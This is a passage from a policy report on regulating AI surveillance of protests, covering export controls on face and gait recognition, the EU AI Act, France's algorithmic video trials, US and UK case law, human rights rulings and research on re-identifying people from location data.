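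Listed companies can also have subsidiaries that are not on the list. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the controls to any business at least 50% owned by a listed organisation, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

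Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) counts 143 additions to the list in March, September and October 2025, and none in the first half of 2026. These totals cover all reasons for listing, so they do not show how often BIS acted over surveillance.

### Face recognition in, person detection out

In July 2024, BIS proposed adding face-recognition systems to the crime-control list and creating a new licence rule for sales to foreign security services (Federal Register, 2024). These changes would have brought American controls much closer to covering protest-policing technology.

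The list entry would have covered software specially designed to analyse and match voices, fingerprints or facial features for face recognition, but it did not mention gait. A company selling a system that identified people only by their walk could have argued that the entry did not apply, even though the system served the same purpose. A company that added gait analysis to a face-recognition system would still have needed a licence for the face-recognition part.

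BIS explicitly excluded software used solely to detect people or objects. It said the new control was aimed at mass surveillance and "crowd scanning", by which it meant scanning faces in a crowd. The control would not have covered software that counted a crowd or measured its speed.

The proposed rule for security services was broader. It defined them as organisations with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from national ministries to city police. It also covered contractors and data centres doing such work for them. Exporters would have needed a licence to supply any item on the US control list to these organisations in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or in states that the United States embargoes or considers sponsors of terrorism.

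This would have solved part of the problem with listing technologies one by one, but an item would still have had to be on the control list. A crowd-counting program might have been listed only because of an unrelated feature, such as encryption. BIS could still have required a licence for an unlisted program by notifying the exporter.

The proposal also tried to protect safety uses by excluding civilian fire, ambulance and rescue services. Where one department combined these services with the police, BIS would have reviewed applications individually to avoid blocking equipment needed to save lives. It gave the same assurance for airports, railway stations and other transport hubs. In a control room like Seoul's, where police and firefighters receive the same density alert, a reviewer would have had to decide which use mattered more.

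BIS estimated that the rule would produce fewer than 200 licence applications, each taking 29.4 minutes to prepare. That is less than 98 hours in total. The estimate leaves out the time companies would have spent investigating their customers, which would probably have been longer.

Industry had already objected to listing technologies. Of the 22 comments BIS received on a 2020 inquiry, 11 favoured controls based on the buyer or use. Exporters argued that many surveillance tools have ordinary uses and that lists quickly become obsolete. They had an interest in narrow controls, but the omission of gait from the 2024 text supports their objection to lists. A rule based on the buyer would not need updating whenever a company developed a new way to identify people.

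The proposal appears to have stalled, and its restrictions are not law. In August 2026, its Federal Register page showed 17 comments and no final rule, although this is weak evidence of what BIS intends.

### China's draft catalogue

China has begun to restrict exports of its own AI, but for different reasons. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), 23 of them concern AI models, agents, computing clusters or information processing.

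Officials and state media have not highlighted any biometric or video-analysis technology in their examples. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions models trained on sensitive national data, agents that serve critical infrastructure or defence, and designs for advanced AI chips. The commerce ministry also cited AI that writes malicious code or helps find software vulnerabilities. But "information processing" is broad enough to include video analysis, so these examples do not rule it out.

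Even if gait identification were listed, the controls might have little effect on foreign police. A ministry spokesperson said the controls would not cover products made with the listed technologies, as reported in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A Chinese company might need permission to transfer the method for building a gait system but not to sell the finished system. The draft also excludes access through apps, websites and online software services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

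The consultation closed on 15 November. Until the ministries adopt a final catalogue, companies must register covered transfers before they make them. Registration gives the Chinese authorities information about who is acquiring the technology, but their stated concerns are national security and the misuse of AI. The announcement does not require them to consider whether a foreign government will use the technology against protesters.

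### Who sells surveillance AI to whom?

China's choices matter because it is a leading supplier. In *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues found that China had a comparative advantage in face recognition and that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import the technology from China.

Between 2008 and 2021, China had 83 trading partners for face recognition and the United States had 48, according to Biometric Update's *How China outsells everyone on facial recognition surveillance*. China's total number of deals was only 10% higher than the American total. If both figures cover the same trade, American exporters made about 57% more deals per partner than Chinese ones. American companies were therefore important suppliers too, though a deal for a city-wide camera system counts the same as one for a small pilot.

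Domestic demand may explain part of China's lead. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* describes a feedback loop between state surveillance and face-recognition companies. Government contracts bring the companies money and can provide data for improving their software, which they can then sell abroad. Western export controls do little to interrupt this loop, although restrictions on parts and chips may raise the companies' costs.

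These studies cover face recognition, and no comparable figures exist for gait or crowd software. Crowd counting would be especially hard to measure because a company may include it in an ordinary camera system without a separate contract.

European companies have also supplied technology for surveillance in China. In *Out of Control* (2020), Amnesty International reported that the French company Morpho, now Idemia, had won a contract to supply face recognition to the Shanghai police. It also reported that the Swedish company Axis had supplied cameras for a surveillance network in Guilin, and that the Dutch company Noldus had sold software for reading facial expressions to Chinese institutions. European rules at the time did not require export licences for these technologies.

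The current catch-all might cover a contract like the one in Shanghai if the software met the definition and the exporter knew of a repressive purpose. It still wouldn't cover cameras like those in Guilin. Amnesty's cases show that European companies supplied the technology, but not how much refusing to supply it would have reduced surveillance.

An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that US companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over 25 years, and had largely designed and built China's surveillance system. Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China's surveillance system* covers a later report by Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress, who argues that the United States has recently given human rights less priority in its China policy.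 Krishnamoorthi is a political opponent of the current administration, but the AP found failures under both parties.

### Ways around a licence

Open-source software is hard to control because the exporter and buyer may never deal with each other. A police force with competent engineers can download a model instead of buying a product. OpenGait, for example, put the code for several gait models in one public code base. US rules generally exempt published software, EU controls exempt software in the public domain, and the Chinese draft excludes technology that is already public.

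A police force that obtained a gait model would still have to retrain it for its own cameras, because gait models lose most of their accuracy on unfamiliar footage. Police can record and label local footage without importing anything, so an export control may stop the delivery of a finished system but not the retraining that most improves its accuracy.

Training can also take place abroad, or the customer can send video to a foreign server and receive only the results. The Manchester drone trial used such an arrangement within Britain, and China's proposed exemption for online services would allow similar ones across borders. Rules written for the transfer of a program are awkward to apply when the program is not transferred.

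US controls on advanced chips are unlikely to limit police use of this software much either. According to AsiaOne, the controls have helped keep American companies ahead in frontier AI. But gait and crowd models are far smaller than frontier models, and a police force can run them on hardware too weak to train one.

Checking the customer's plans is harder still for a tool with ordinary civilian uses. A city may buy crowd analytics for a railway station and later connect it to cameras on a protest route. An exporter that assessed the original sale honestly and correctly may never learn about the change unless the contract gives it access to the settings or a right to inspect the system.

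If another supplier is available, refusing an export licence may only raise the price. Suppose a police ministry can buy a European system for €10 million or an equally good Chinese system for €11 million. If the European licence is refused, the ministry pays €1 million more for the same capability. If the Chinese system is worse or takes two years longer to install, the refusal also reduces or delays that capability.

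There is still a case for some controls, especially on gait identification, where a supplier may provide training data, adapt the model and maintain the system for years. Losing that help sets a buyer back more than losing access to a downloadable program. Controls imposed by several governments together would also leave a buyer with fewer substitutes than controls imposed by one. No study appears to have measured these effects for gait or crowd software, so how much surveillance the controls prevent is unknown.

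The duty to investigate customers can matter even when the authority approves the sale. The EU guidelines encourage companies to record risks, share their findings with national authorities and stop activities that contribute to abuses. If a company asks a police force which cameras it will use and whom it wants to find, and the police respond with a list of protesters, the company can no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know the intended use.

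## How does the law now treat movement analysis and biometric identification?

EU law bans police from identifying people in real time in public places, whether by gait or by face, except for a short list of purposes. It sets few specific limits on software that counts crowds. France is stricter, and its highest administrative court has ruled that a city needs statutory authority even to have its cameras flag badly parked cars. But since the summer of 2026, France's statute on such software has no longer barred its use at political demonstrations. The United States has no general federal law on biometric identification or movement analysis and leaves most questions to the courts. Britain has consulted on a single law covering both.

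### Gait under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Its introductory recitals list gait among these characteristics, along with the face, voice and body shape. The Act defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Software that compares the gaits of people on a street with a police database of recorded gaits meets this definition, regardless of its accuracy.

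Software that follows an unnamed marcher from one camera to the next is harder to classify. If it uses gait or build, it compares biometric data, but only with clips recorded a few minutes earlier. A police lawyer could argue that those clips are not a reference database and that linking two of them does not establish anyone's identity. That argument weakens once an officer stops the marcher and writes down their name, because every linked clip then shows a known person. Software that matches a red jacket is further outside the definition because a jacket is not a bodily characteristic. The uncertainty matters because following someone for an afternoon is the most realistic use of gait software.

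The Act bans police from using remote biometric identification in real time in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it:

- to search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find someone suspected of an offence on a fixed list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

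Even then, the member state must have passed a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

The list of offences includes murder, kidnapping and armed robbery, so police could in principle look for a murder suspect among demonstrators. It leaves out blocking a road and joining a banned march, but it also covers sabotage and environmental crime, and a prosecutor might try to treat some forms of direct action as sabotage. The four-year threshold would exclude minor cases.

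Police who search recorded footage face lighter rules. The Act treats this as a high-risk use and allows it under conditions. Officers looking for a particular suspect must request approval within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. They may not search without any link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission treats the delay between recording and search as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Police can therefore wait until a square has emptied and run the same software on the same footage under the lighter rules.

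The AI Act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or surveillance cameras. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the ban does not cover other biometric data. A company that collected gait data on thousands of strangers from camera footage would therefore not breach this ban, but it would still be subject to data protection law.

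### Counts, alerts and intentions

A density map does not use biometric data to identify anyone, and crowd counting does not appear on the Act's list of high-risk uses. However, the list does include systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritise their calls, so a program that ranks junctions and directs ambulances and police to them could count as high-risk. A program that only reports six people per square metre probably would not.

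Alerts about individuals are more likely to count as high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes systems that police use to profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting offences. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour, location or movements. Software that scores a man's movements as suspicious because he has circled a station entrance four times seems to meet that definition. A rule that triggers an alert when more than ten people stand at a density of five per square metre does not, because it does not evaluate any individual.

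Software meant to predict what people are about to do falls into another category, "emotion recognition", which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Employers and schools generally may not use such systems, but police can, as a high-risk use. The recitals exclude the mere detection of an obvious gesture, so a program that reports a raised arm is not emotion recognition unless it also infers that the person intends to attack someone. A seller might therefore avoid the category just by labelling the alert "arm raised" and leaving the officer to infer the intention.

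The Act also bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban would cover a program that rated people as likely rioters from their age and home address. It does little to restrict alerts about movement, because these are based on something the person has done.

The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as testing accuracy, keeping logs and arranging human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's approval procedure for searching recorded footage does not apply until then either.

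The EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement fills some of the gap. It lets police process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and national or EU law authorises it. Processing other personal data must also have a basis in law, but the standard is necessity rather than strict necessity. A recording of recognisable marchers is personal data even if the software never names them, so police who use it to count a crowd still need a lawful purpose and a limit on how long they keep the video.

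### The French conditions of 2023

The 2023 law behind France's Olympic trial allowed alerts about listed events but prohibited face recognition, any biometric identification system and any use of biometric data.

More than sixty members of parliament challenged the law, partly on the ground that it threatened the right to demonstrate. The court that reviews French statutes before they take effect upheld it. As the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) explains, the judges accepted that the software does not change how cameras collect images. But they reasoned that systematic, automated analysis can greatly increase the number and precision of the facts that police extract from those images. Parliament therefore had to add special safeguards, even though nobody was being identified. The judges relied on these:

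- **Occasion.** The law confined the software to sporting, recreational and cultural events where people were at particular risk. A risk to property was not enough.
- **Permission.** The prefect, the state's representative in each department, had to give reasons and specify the event, the area and the duration. Permission lasted at most a month, though the prefect could renew it.
- **Events.** The government had to list the events after consulting the CNIL and make sure that software could detect them without biometric data.
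- **Consequences.** An alert could only draw someone's attention. It could not by itself justify a decision about an individual, and the software could not connect automatically to other personal data.

The law stated that a prefect "may" end an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer held, but the judges ruled that the prefect must then end it immediately.

The challengers had also argued that software cannot detect some of the events without processing biometric data. The French law defines biometric data as characteristics that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, so software that analyses a body to see whether it has fallen over does not use them. The AI Act's definition does not mention unique identification. The same fall detector might therefore process biometric data under the AI Act but not under the French law, although it would not identify anyone.

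Outside the trial, a decree has since 2012 let French police identify suspects by comparing their photographs with those in the TAJ, the national file of police records. The decree covers faces but not gait. The trial software cannot send a picture to the TAJ, but an officer can take an image from the ordinary recording and run the comparison separately.

### Parked cars in Nice

The Olympic law raised the possibility that cities could use similar software without a statute, provided it identified nobody. Nice had tried this with a program that monitored streets outside schools during opening hours and alerted the municipal police when it detected an illegally parked vehicle. The CNIL inspected the city's systems in April 2023 and concluded in May 2025 that existing law did not permit the school parking program. Nice asked France's highest administrative court to annul that opinion.

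In January 2026, the Conseil d'État ruled in *Commune de Nice* (2026) that the law did not authorise the city's program for automated analysis of street camera footage. The statute on street cameras allows public authorities to film for purposes that include traffic offences and the protection of public buildings. It does not mention automated analysis, and the court declined to treat that omission as permission and found no other provision that would authorise the program. Nice argued that its software was not high-risk under the AI Act, but the court held that this made no difference.

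The ruling shows that software can be harmless enough to avoid the AI Act's strictest duties and still lack a legal basis in France. The program detected parked cars, a use far removed from identifying protesters, so a city could hardly defend an unauthorised system that monitored people gathering. The legality of purely statistical uses is less certain, because the CNIL accepts some anonymous counting and the Nice case concerned live alerts to police. A force that used the same cameras to produce attendance figures a week later would have a better argument than one that received the count during the march.

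### From the Olympics to 2030

A French trial was meant to end in March 2025. Parliament first added an extension to a law on transport security, but the constitutional judges removed it in April 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group, the judges found that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill. Parliament then used the law on the 2030 Winter Olympics to continue the trial until the end of 2027.

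The next extension came in a wide-ranging security law known as RIPOST, which also deals with illegal raves, stunt riding and fireworks aimed at police. It runs the trial until 31 December 2030. The text that parliament passed in July 2026, published by the Sénat, keeps the purpose of preventing terrorism or serious harm to people. But it adds two kinds of place to those that already qualified:

- places hosting "events" of any kind that are particularly exposed to those risks because of their size or the circumstances
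- buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to the same risks, permanently or in exceptional circumstances, together with their surroundings

The interior minister decides which buildings and places go on the list. Permission lasts up to a month for an event and up to three months for a place exposed because of exceptional circumstances, and both are renewable. For a permanently exposed place, it lasts as long as the permission for the cameras themselves, which is normally five years. In the July text, the three-month limit applies only to exceptional circumstances, so software around a permanently exposed building could run for much longer without a new decision. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) instead describes the limit as three months, renewable indefinitely.

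Before parliament debated the bill, the Conseil d'État warned the government about this pattern in its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026). It drew attention to security measures that ministers justify by exceptional circumstances and parliament later makes permanent or extends in stages. The remark concerned the bill as a whole, but the trial, which began with one summer's sporting events, is among the provisions it fits best.

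Parliament refused one extension. Deputies had voted to let shopkeepers try the software, but a joint committee of both chambers removed the clause. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Caure, Albertini and colleagues, 2026) records that the Senate's negotiator considered the clause risky for privacy. Sacha Houlié, a deputy who had supported the Olympic trial, told the committee that the technology had not proved itself and that he struggled to understand why anyone wanted to extend it. The trial's results support his view, since it produced few useful alerts and almost no evidence on crowd movement. A separate bill to extend the technology to general use went to the Senate's law committee on 12 May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026).

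### Are French demonstrations covered?

The new text probably covers protests, if the prefect can show a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The 2023 law excluded political marches by limiting the kinds of event, but the word "events" in the new text has no such limit. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), the government explains that the trial should extend to events of a political nature, such as an international summit. Summits attract protests, often in the surrounding streets, and the software can be used there too. A march past a listed building would also come into the software's view, whatever the march was about.

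A court could still read the word more narrowly, since the example is a meeting of officials, not a street protest. A prefect would also have to justify the risk for each authorisation. Worry about broken windows would not be enough, nor would a march's failure to notify the authorities. But a large march during a period of terrorist threat could meet the test even if nobody expected the marchers themselves to be violent.

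In June, the deputies Bernalicis, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Amendement n° CL458* to bar the software from political, trade-union and protest gatherings and marches. They also wanted an annual public report on how many authorisations prefects had given, for what kinds of event and with what results. The amendment lapsed in committee without a vote, probably because the committee had deleted the whole article it would have changed. The government then restored the article in the full chamber without the exclusion for protests, and the text that parliament passed in July does not contain that exclusion either.

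The constitutional judges upheld most of RIPOST on 14 August 2026 but struck down several provisions, RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports. By 1 September the law had appeared in the official journal, according to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026). The video trial remains in the law, now as article 50. It operates without one of the limits on which the judges based their approval in 2023.

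RIPOST also changes the rules for vehicles, where movement and identity are hard to separate. La Quadrature du Net reports that the law extends the retention period for number-plate records to a year and lets officials consult past journeys outside a judicial investigation. Intelligence services may analyse the journeys with algorithms. The ban on biometric data does not cover number plates, because they are not bodily characteristics. A protester who drives to a march may therefore be easier to find afterwards than one who walks past a camera running the trial software.

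The same Sénat text shows that a legislature can authorise trajectory analysis for a narrow purpose. Motorway staff may test cameras on their vehicles with software that analyses the path and speed of traffic, solely to warn workers and drivers of danger. The text prohibits face recognition and any automatic connection to other personal data, and staff must delete or anonymise ordinary recordings after thirty days.

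### Warrants for nameless dots

In the United States, no federal statute sets general conditions for police use of face or gait recognition, although some states and cities restrict face recognition. The main limit on this use is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant before a search. Courts traditionally held that people have little privacy in movements that anyone on the street could see.

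The Supreme Court qualified that idea in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained phone company records that gave 12,898 locations for a robbery suspect over 127 days, or about 100 a day. The justices held, by five votes to four, that this was a search and generally needed a warrant. A long record of movements reveals far more about someone's life than any one sighting, and the government could trace the past movements of a person nobody had suspected at the time. The majority said its ruling did not call into question ordinary tools such as security cameras.

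*Carpenter* concerned a named man's phone, while *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, three years later (2021), concerned aerial photographs that showed each person as a single pixel, with no visible face, clothing or walk. During 2020, planes working for the Baltimore police had photographed around 90% of the city once a second in daylight, for up to twelve hours a day. Analysts could follow a person from a crime scene to a building, then check cameras and plate readers on the ground along the route. The police kept the images for 45 days.

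The city argued that nobody could be identified from a dot. The federal appeals court for the region disagreed by eight votes to seven, holding that police conducted a search when they accessed the data. The majority reasoned that people usually start and end the day at home, so analysts could work out who a dot was from its movements and other records. The planes did not fly at night, which broke each track, but analysts could often pick up the same person again the next day. The court therefore considered what police could deduce by combining the anonymous tracks with other data, rather than what a single image showed.

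This is the clearest American ruling that analysing people's movements without knowing their names can need a warrant, but it binds federal courts in only five states: Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia, North Carolina and South Carolina. It also concerned weeks of stored data on nearly a whole city, which the majority distinguished from following someone for a short time. A drone that filmed one march for three hours would be much closer to the short-term observation that courts have long allowed. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held that police needed no warrant to look into a back garden from a plane in public airspace.

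*Chatrie v. United States* raises a similar problem with phones. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant ordering Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres during one hour. Google first supplied data on 19 devices without names. Police then asked for more location data on nine of them, and finally for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

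The trial judge found that the warrant was invalid because police had no particular reason to suspect most of the people it covered, but allowed the evidence because the detective had acted in good faith. In 2025, the appeals court that had decided the Baltimore case upheld the result in a single sentence because its judges were too divided to agree on the reasoning, including whether a search had taken place. Another appeals court held in 2024 that such warrants are always unconstitutional. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to consider whether the search in Chatrie's case violated the Fourth Amendment, and heard argument that April.

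If police made a request of this kind for a square during a demonstration, they would first receive a list, without names, of nearly everyone who had attended with a phone. They would then choose which of those people to identify. But *Chatrie* concerns data that the government compelled a company to hand over. It does not directly address agencies that buy similar data on the advertising market, as Webloc's customers do.

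Protesters who challenge surveillance under the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, need to show more than that its existence deters them from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people made that argument against the US Army's monitoring of civilian political activity. The Supreme Court held five to four that they could not sue over this deterrence alone, without a more specific harm.

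### Britain's single framework

No British statute deals specifically with police face recognition. Officers rely on general common-law powers, data protection law, human rights law and official guidance. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, biometric data include behavioural characteristics that can identify someone, so gait is covered. Without the person's consent, police may process such data for identification only if this is strictly necessary for law enforcement and meets further conditions.

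The leading case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), arose partly from a 2018 protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff, where South Wales Police used live face recognition while Ed Bridges was demonstrating. The Court of Appeal found the force's use of the technology unlawful, mainly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The judges did not ban the technology, and police forces responded by writing more detailed policies. A force that wanted to try gait identification would have to answer the same objections.

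Fewer specific rules apply to crowd analysis that does not identify individuals. The drone trial at Old Trafford in Manchester still had to comply with data protection law because the video showed people, but the strict-necessity test for biometric identification would not apply to a map that shows people only as dots.

On 4 December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of biometrics, face recognition and similar technologies. It proposed to include object recognition software and "inferential" technologies, which are used to infer a person's emotions or behaviour from their body and movements. Gait identification and alerts about suspicious movement would then fall under one statute, though not necessarily under the same conditions. It is less clear whether the framework would cover a pure head count, because counting involves no inference about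 any individual. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and until parliament legislates, *Bridges* and data protection law remain the main constraints.

### A cardboard figure in the Moscow metro

The European Convention on Human Rights also binds Britain and France. The European Court of Human Rights applied it to face recognition and protest in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

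Russia did not say how police had found him so quickly, and the judges accepted that police had used face recognition, first on the pictures and then live through the metro's cameras. They found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. He had posed no danger, the offence was minor, and Russian law set few limits on when police could use the technology. The judges required a high level of justification for face recognition, and the highest for live use, but did not rule it out entirely. Their reasoning would apply to gait with little change, because they objected to police using biometric data to trace a peaceful protester.

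*Glukhin* offers less guidance on software that never identifies anyone by name. In *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the same court accepted that a guard watching a public place on screen sees roughly what a passer-by would see. The right to private life can apply once a systematic or permanent record exists. A crowd-density figure that a control room uses and discards is therefore easy to defend, but a stored record of everyone's movements needs a clear legal basis even if it contains no names.

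Police can violate the Convention by keeping records of protest, even without advanced software. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), police had stored notes about an elderly man's attendance at demonstrations in a database on "domestic extremism", although he had never been violent. The court found a violation, partly because the records revealed his political opinions and there was no effective limit on how long police could keep them. A number-plate search that recorded who had driven to a rally would produce very similar information.

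The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects peaceful assembly in more than 170 countries. The committee of experts that monitors the treaty interpreted this right in General Comment 37 (2020). The committee accepts that surveillance can help detect threats of violence at an assembly but warns that it can also deter people from attending. It says that participants keep their right to privacy when they gather in public, and it mentions face recognition and other technologies that can identify individuals in a crowd. Authorities should also generally let participants remain anonymous, including by covering their faces, unless their conduct gives grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason.

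The committee's guidance covers any collection of information about an assembly, not only identification. Collection must respect privacy, and authorities must never use the information to intimidate or harass participants. States also have a duty to protect people who assemble, so they have good reason to measure crowd density where a crush is possible. Courts and governments take general comments seriously, but the comments do not bind them as a treaty does.

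The table sets the two activities side by side.

| Legal system | Identifying a person by face or gait | Analysing movement without a name |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Live police use banned, with three exceptions that need national law and outside approval; searches of recordings high-risk | No specific duties for simple density counts; alerts that profile individuals can be high-risk from December 2027 |
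| France | Banned in the video trial; police may separately compare faces with their records | Live alerts need a statute; the trial runs to the end of 2030 and does not exclude demonstrations |
| United States | No general federal statute; some state and local limits | Short observation usually allowed; long-term tracking of a whole city needs a warrant in five states |
| Britain | Strict necessity, and clear policies on whom police seek and where | General data protection and human rights law; new framework proposed |
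| European Convention | High level of justification, highest for live use | Clear legal basis once police keep systematic records |
| UN covenant | Anonymity at assemblies unless there are grounds for arrest or similar reasons | Allowed for protection, never for intimidation |

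## Should movement analysis be governed differently from biometric identification?

Software that only counts a crowd can reasonably have lighter rules than face recognition. Software that follows or picks out individuals should have much the same rules as face recognition, even if it doesn't identify them by name. Many existing laws apply stricter rules only when people are identified, but police can follow a protester, stop them or clear them out of a square without knowing who they are. Crowd counting also needs limits on what police may do to an assembly based on the count, which privacy rules don't provide.

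### Three answers

The French government argues for lighter rules first on the grounds that the software does not identify people. French authorities have called face recognition a red line, according to Reuters' *How France plans to use AI to keep Paris 2024 safe* (2024). Matthias Houllier, a co-founder of Wintics, told Reuters that identification was "technically excluded" because his company's algorithms contain no method for it. Officials also said the technology could help stop an attack like the one in Nice in 2016, when a man drove a truck into a crowd. The Paris police chief, Laurent Nunez, said "all the lights are green" after a test at a Depeche Mode concert.

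The Comité d'évaluation makes the argument more carefully. It says that cameras produce more images than staff can watch, so software that directs their attention helps people decide without deciding for them. The committee concluded that the trial, as it stood, did not infringe public liberties in its design or operation, and the Sénat cited that conclusion as a reason to extend the trial. But the trial excluded political demonstrations, so the conclusion offers little support for using the software at a march.

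La Quadrature du Net wants the same rules for movement analysis and biometric identification. Under EU data protection law, biometric data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The group's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) argues that this doesn't require a name. It cites guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under those guidelines, a system that follows particular visitors around a shopping centre by their physical characteristics is already a method of biometric identification.

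Software that follows a marcher from camera to camera works in much the same way. La Quadrature extends the point to alerts. If a system reports that a man in a black hood and red shoes has drawn on a metro carriage, an officer has to pick him out from everyone else on the platform before acting. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban on all automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including gait.

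Amnesty International worries that an operator might later enable face recognition, which Katia Roux of its French section described to Reuters as "simply a configuration choice". She and Houllier can both be right, because Wintics can make promises about its own algorithms but not about what other software an operator runs on the same video.

Writing for La Quadrature and four other French associations, Piédallu, Dujardin and colleagues (2023) warned the constitutional judges in *Contribution extérieure* that an algorithm trained at sporting events could later be used to monitor a demonstration, even if the supplier had deleted the training images. There was no technical barrier to this, and French law has not prevented it since the summer of 2026.

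La Quadrature's argument is weaker for simple counts. The group contends that even counting requires the software to recognise each person. That is largely true of counting people who cross a line, because the software must avoid counting anyone twice. But software can estimate crowd density from a single frame, without linking anyone to an earlier image.

UN human rights experts and Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, put more weight on how the authorities use a system. A UN toolkit for police, issued under Clément Voule, then the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, says there should be "no blanket authorization" for digital technologies at peaceful protests. The toolkit covers ordinary cameras and drones as well as face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*. Privacy International's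 *PI's submission the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom assembly 2023* (2023) argues that surveillance introduced to facilitate assemblies must genuinely help people take part. In *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, Voule's successor, Gina Romero, says she wants governments to assess surveillance systems as a whole and by their cumulative harm.

None of them treats identification as harmless. Privacy International says police should never use face recognition to identify peaceful protesters. But dispersing a crowd ends the assembly even if officers identify no one. If the effect on an assembly matters, a density map that a commander uses to clear a square calls for different rules from the same map used to help stewards open a gate.

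La Quadrature du Net (2023) rejects this kind of grading. Its note to parliament called legalisation "by use" a dead end, mainly because it would shift the burden of proof. Under the existing rules on biometric data, police must show that they strictly need the technology. If the law instead weighs risks against benefits, police can point to the latest crime, while the public has to prove a diffuse harm that researchers struggle to measure. The necessity test can carry weight in court. In a 2020 case about drones over demonstrations, the Conseil d'État faulted the interior minister for not showing why police could not keep gatherings safe without drones.

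This is a good reason to leave the burden of proof with the police, but a legislature can do that and still write different rules for different uses. It could require proof that even a density map is necessary, which a city expecting 50,000 people in a narrow street could easily provide.

### Can a nameless track lead to a name?

The case for lighter rules on movement analysis depends partly on anonymous movement records staying anonymous. De Montjoye and colleagues tested this in 2013 with fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. According to their abstract, quoted in OODA Loop's *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people when the data gave their locations every hour, to the nearest antenna.

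Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, define the measure, called unicity, as

*ε*ₚ = (traces that *p* of their own points, chosen at random, match uniquely) / (all traces).

Blurring the data does little to make a person's movements less distinctive. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would leave about 79% of the original uniqueness. Halving the uniqueness would require data about 1,000 times coarser.

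Critics replied that people stand out less in larger datasets, and one estimated that about 1% could be singled out among some 20 million people. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this on three months of data from a million people and found that four points were enough to single out 98% of them. Their model estimates 93% for a population of 60 million. They could prove a minimum of only 22%, but this rose to 87% with a fifth point. The share also varies with how people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points were enough to single out nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen.

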